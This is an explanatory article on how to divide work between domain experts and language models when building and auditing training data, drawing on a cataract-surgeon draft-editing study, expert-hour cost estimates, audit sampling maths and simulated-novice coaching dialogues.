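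Expert labels contain mistakes too. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used models to recompute the answers to a medical calculation test and sent disagreements to physicians. Errors in the original answers had made current models look less accurate than they were. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025), a model found some diagnoses that human annotators had missed. When a model and an expert label disagree, a developer should have someone review the case before deciding which is wrong.

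### Doctors who edit model drafts

Many projects have an expert correct a model's draft. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital, all of whom performed at least ten cataract operations a week. The test used 144 common questions from a chatbot for cataract patients.

Three doctors answered each question. One wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and the third told the model what to change. Two other doctors then rated each of the 432 answers for accuracy, completeness and likely harm without knowing how it had been produced.

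| Measure | Written from scratch | Edited directly | Edited by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52.0 seconds | 27.9 seconds | 46.4 seconds |
| Drafts the doctor changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50.2 seconds | 85.3 seconds |
| Average length | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

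Answers from both kinds of editing scored significantly higher on all three qualities. There were few harmful answers, so the gap between seven and five could easily be chance. An answer the paper cites as low in accuracy and high in harm told patients to resume their daily activities after surgery, without mentioning any limits. Answers written from scratch were about a quarter as long as the edited ones, so doctors may have left out precautions they would have mentioned in person.

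The drafts also had errors. One included an instruction for patients to fast for six hours, although cataract surgery usually needs only local anaesthetic and two hours without food. A doctor corrected the claim in another that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye.

Almost all of the time saved by direct editing came from drafts that doctors accepted unchanged. Changing a draft took them about as long as writing an answer themselves. The averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they accepted, which is enough time to read a short paragraph but not to look anything up.

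Some of those drafts should probably have been changed. Doctors may have left them alone because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of using one's own judgement. One draft allowed patients to wash their hair after a week. The doctor would have told them to wait two weeks but left the draft unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". In a training set, that answer would carry a doctor's approval, and the student would learn advice that the doctor doesn't give. Another participant worried that reading such drafts could change how doctors think.

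The drafts also lacked local detail. Doctors changed prices from dollars to rupees, used the name of the operation that is common in India, and told patients to avoid dust and strong sun. One said that advice about swimming depends on whether the patient uses a pool in the city or a borewell in a village. Sharma and colleagues hadn't told GPT-4o that the patients were in India. Doing so would have prevented some of these problems, but the model would still have lacked details about individual patients, such as where they swim. Hospitals may also prefer uniform advice, since surgeons at the same hospital can disagree about when a patient should come back.

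The study can't show whether the doctors' changes made the drafts safer, because nobody separately rated the originals. The drafts also came from GPT-4o, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. If so, doctors would have fewer errors to catch and perhaps even less reason to read carefully.

### What the time costs

The study's averages give a rough price for expert work. For 10,000 short answers:

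| Method | Calculation | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write from scratch | 10,000 × 52.0 / 3,600 | 144 |
| Edit drafts directly | 10,000 × 27.9 / 3,600 | 78 |
| Edit by instruction | 10,000 × 46.4 / 3,600 | 129 |
| Edit directly, with every draft needing a change | 10,000 × 50.2 / 3,600 | 139 |

At $50 an hour, writing would cost about $7,200 and direct editing $3,900. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the rate for labelling by cancer specialists at up to $500 an hour, at which writing would cost about $72,000 and editing $39,000. The saving of 67 hours depends on experts accepting about three-quarters of the drafts. If every draft needed work, editing would save only five hours.

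An audit is much cheaper. Experts check a random sample, and the developer uses the result to estimate the error rate in the whole set. If a fraction p of the answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean audit can't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Random checks with no errors | Highest error rate not ruled out | Wrong answers in a set of 10,000 |
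|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

At two minutes per answer, 300 checks take ten hours and 3,000 take 100 hours. Confirming an error rate below 0.1% would therefore take more expert time than editing all 10,000 drafts at the cataract doctors' pace. But those doctors read quickly, and their editing doesn't provide a measured error rate.

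The calculation assumes that auditors notice every error. If automation bias makes them miss half, a clean audit of 300 answers rules out only error rates above about 2%. One way to measure the miss rate is to mix in answers with known mistakes and count how many the auditors catch.

A random audit also provides little information about rare cases. If 2% of the answers concern patients on warfarin, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if all six are correct, the error rate in that group could still be 39%. The developer should therefore draw a separate sample from each dangerous category.

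### Experts who talk to simulated patients or novices

The roles can also be reversed, with a model asking the questions and a person answering them. In *Building Scaffolding Dialogue Data with LLM-Simulated Novices*, Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025) did this for the coaching of university teachers. They had first tried to record real coaching sessions, but privacy worries and scheduling limited them to four in two months.

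The tool SimInstruct uses GPT-4 models to play a teacher with a classroom problem, such as keeping students engaged in an online course. Eighteen experienced coaches had 123 conversations with these simulated teachers. The coaches earned $50 an hour, and each conversation took an estimated 5 to 20 minutes, so their time cost about $500 to $2,050 in total. At that pace, 10,000 conversations would take about 830 to 3,300 hours.

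Having real experts coach a simulated novice keeps expert judgement in every reply and doesn't expose anyone's private problems. The method's weakness is the simulated novice. Real teachers often reject a suggestion, but the model kept agreeing even though its instructions allowed it to refuse, so the coaches had no chance to show how to handle resistance. The novice's personality also affected the data, since coaches wrote about 87 more words to extroverted characters.

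The 123 conversations were too few for fine-tuning, so GPT-4o mini used them as examples to write 1,415 new ones. A small Llama 2 model trained on this larger set scored higher than GPT-4o for coaching. Two human raters gave it 2.67 out of 3 for asking questions that prompt reflection, compared with 1.76 for GPT-4o. Chen, Molnar and colleagues didn't train a model on the experts' conversations alone or on dialogues written without them, so the result doesn't show how much the experts contributed.

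*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team made such choices. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks with three developers building a chatbot to give teaching advice. The project appears to be the one behind SimInstruct, since both papers come from the same university and describe 18 experts talking to a simulated teacher, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

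The team wanted real consultations, settled for a few staged ones, and then turned to the simulator. The simulator produced too little data, so the team generated about 1,000 synthetic dialogues. It ran out of time to check them and evaluated only the model it trained on them. Experts helped write the criteria for that evaluation, but they found it tedious to rate whole conversations, so the developers and a model judge did the rating instead. Each shortcut solved a practical problem, but together they left most of the training data without expert review.

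One of the experts could manage only two or three simulated conversations at a time because the problems became repetitive, and was uneasy about giving professional "tips and tricks" to a system that might take over the work. Several said they took part because they trusted the university and would have been less comfortable helping a company. A developer who relies on experts' goodwill should tell them how it will use their answers, including whether a model will imitate them to produce more data.

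### The best case for each side

The strongest argument for replacing experts is that real experts are often rushed, brief and inconsistent. On consultations, GPT-5.4 outscored specialists who had unlimited time. Cataract surgeons who wrote their own answers produced twice as many harmful ones as surgeons who started from a draft. Experts also mislabel data, tire of repetitive work and approve drafts they don't fully agree with. A developer who pays for 10,000 expert answers may get worse answers and cover fewer dangerous cases than one who spends the money on better instructions and a careful audit. As models improve, expert editing will add less, and it may eventually make answers worse.

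The first argument for keeping experts is that we need them to measure how well models perform. Doctors wrote the HealthBench criteria and rated the cataract answers. Without them, the only check would be another model, which may make the same mistakes as the teacher model. Model errors also tend to repeat. One teacher model can leave the same warning out of thousands of dialogues, whereas nine surgeons will forget different precautions. Experts also have local knowledge and tacit judgement that no guideline covers. In medicine, a licensed person is also responsible for the advice.

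The two arguments mostly concern different jobs. The evidence for using models is strongest for writing, where they have matched or beaten specialists, and weakest for deciding which dangers to cover and what counts as a good answer. A sensible policy would therefore move experts from routine writing to those decisions, except where only a specialist can check the answers.

### Who should do which job

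To decide which work stays with experts, it helps to ask whether a wrong answer could seriously hurt someone and whether a calculation, a database or a current guideline can determine the right answer. The suggestions below are a starting point, and no single study has tested them.

| Job | Low stakes, checkable | Low stakes, not checkable | High stakes, checkable | High stakes, not checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
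| Choosing cases | Model, with quotas | Model, with an expert reading the list of topics | Experts list the dangers and a model writes the cases | Experts list the dangers and add cases from practice |
| Writing answers | Model | Model | Model, with a program checking every answer | Experts write some, and edit model drafts for the rest |
| Labelling or correcting | Program | Several models, with experts settling disagreements | Program, plus an expert audit of each dangerous category | Experts label every dangerous case, and models label the rest |
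| Judging the trained model | Program | Model judge that experts have tested on a sample | Program, with experts reviewing the failures | Experts who don't know which model they are rating |

One assistant's tasks can fall into several columns. Wording an appointment reminder is low-stakes work with no single right answer. The maximum dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult is a high-stakes fact that a program can look up. Deciding whether to ask a patient on warfarin a second time about a fall is also high-stakes, but no database contains the answer.

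Existing projects offer ways to use less expert time in the harder columns. For *RealICU* (2026), physicians agreed on labels for 930 periods of intensive care. The researchers tested a model against those labels and then used it to label 11,862 periods. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) sends experts the items on which a model has low confidence, along with a random sample of the others. The random sample is essential because a model can be confidently wrong. The final judging still needs experts. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a model judge agreed substantially with medical experts on whether answers were correct (Cohen's kappa of 0.649), but not closely enough to replace them.

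Any such division of work will need revising as models change. A team can test its current division by repeating the cataract study on a small scale and adding the comparison it lacked. Specialists would rate unedited drafts, edited drafts and answers written from scratch, without knowing which was which. If editing made no difference on ordinary questions but prevented harm on questions about bleeding, the team could stop paying for edits to ordinary answers and use those hours for the bleeding cases.
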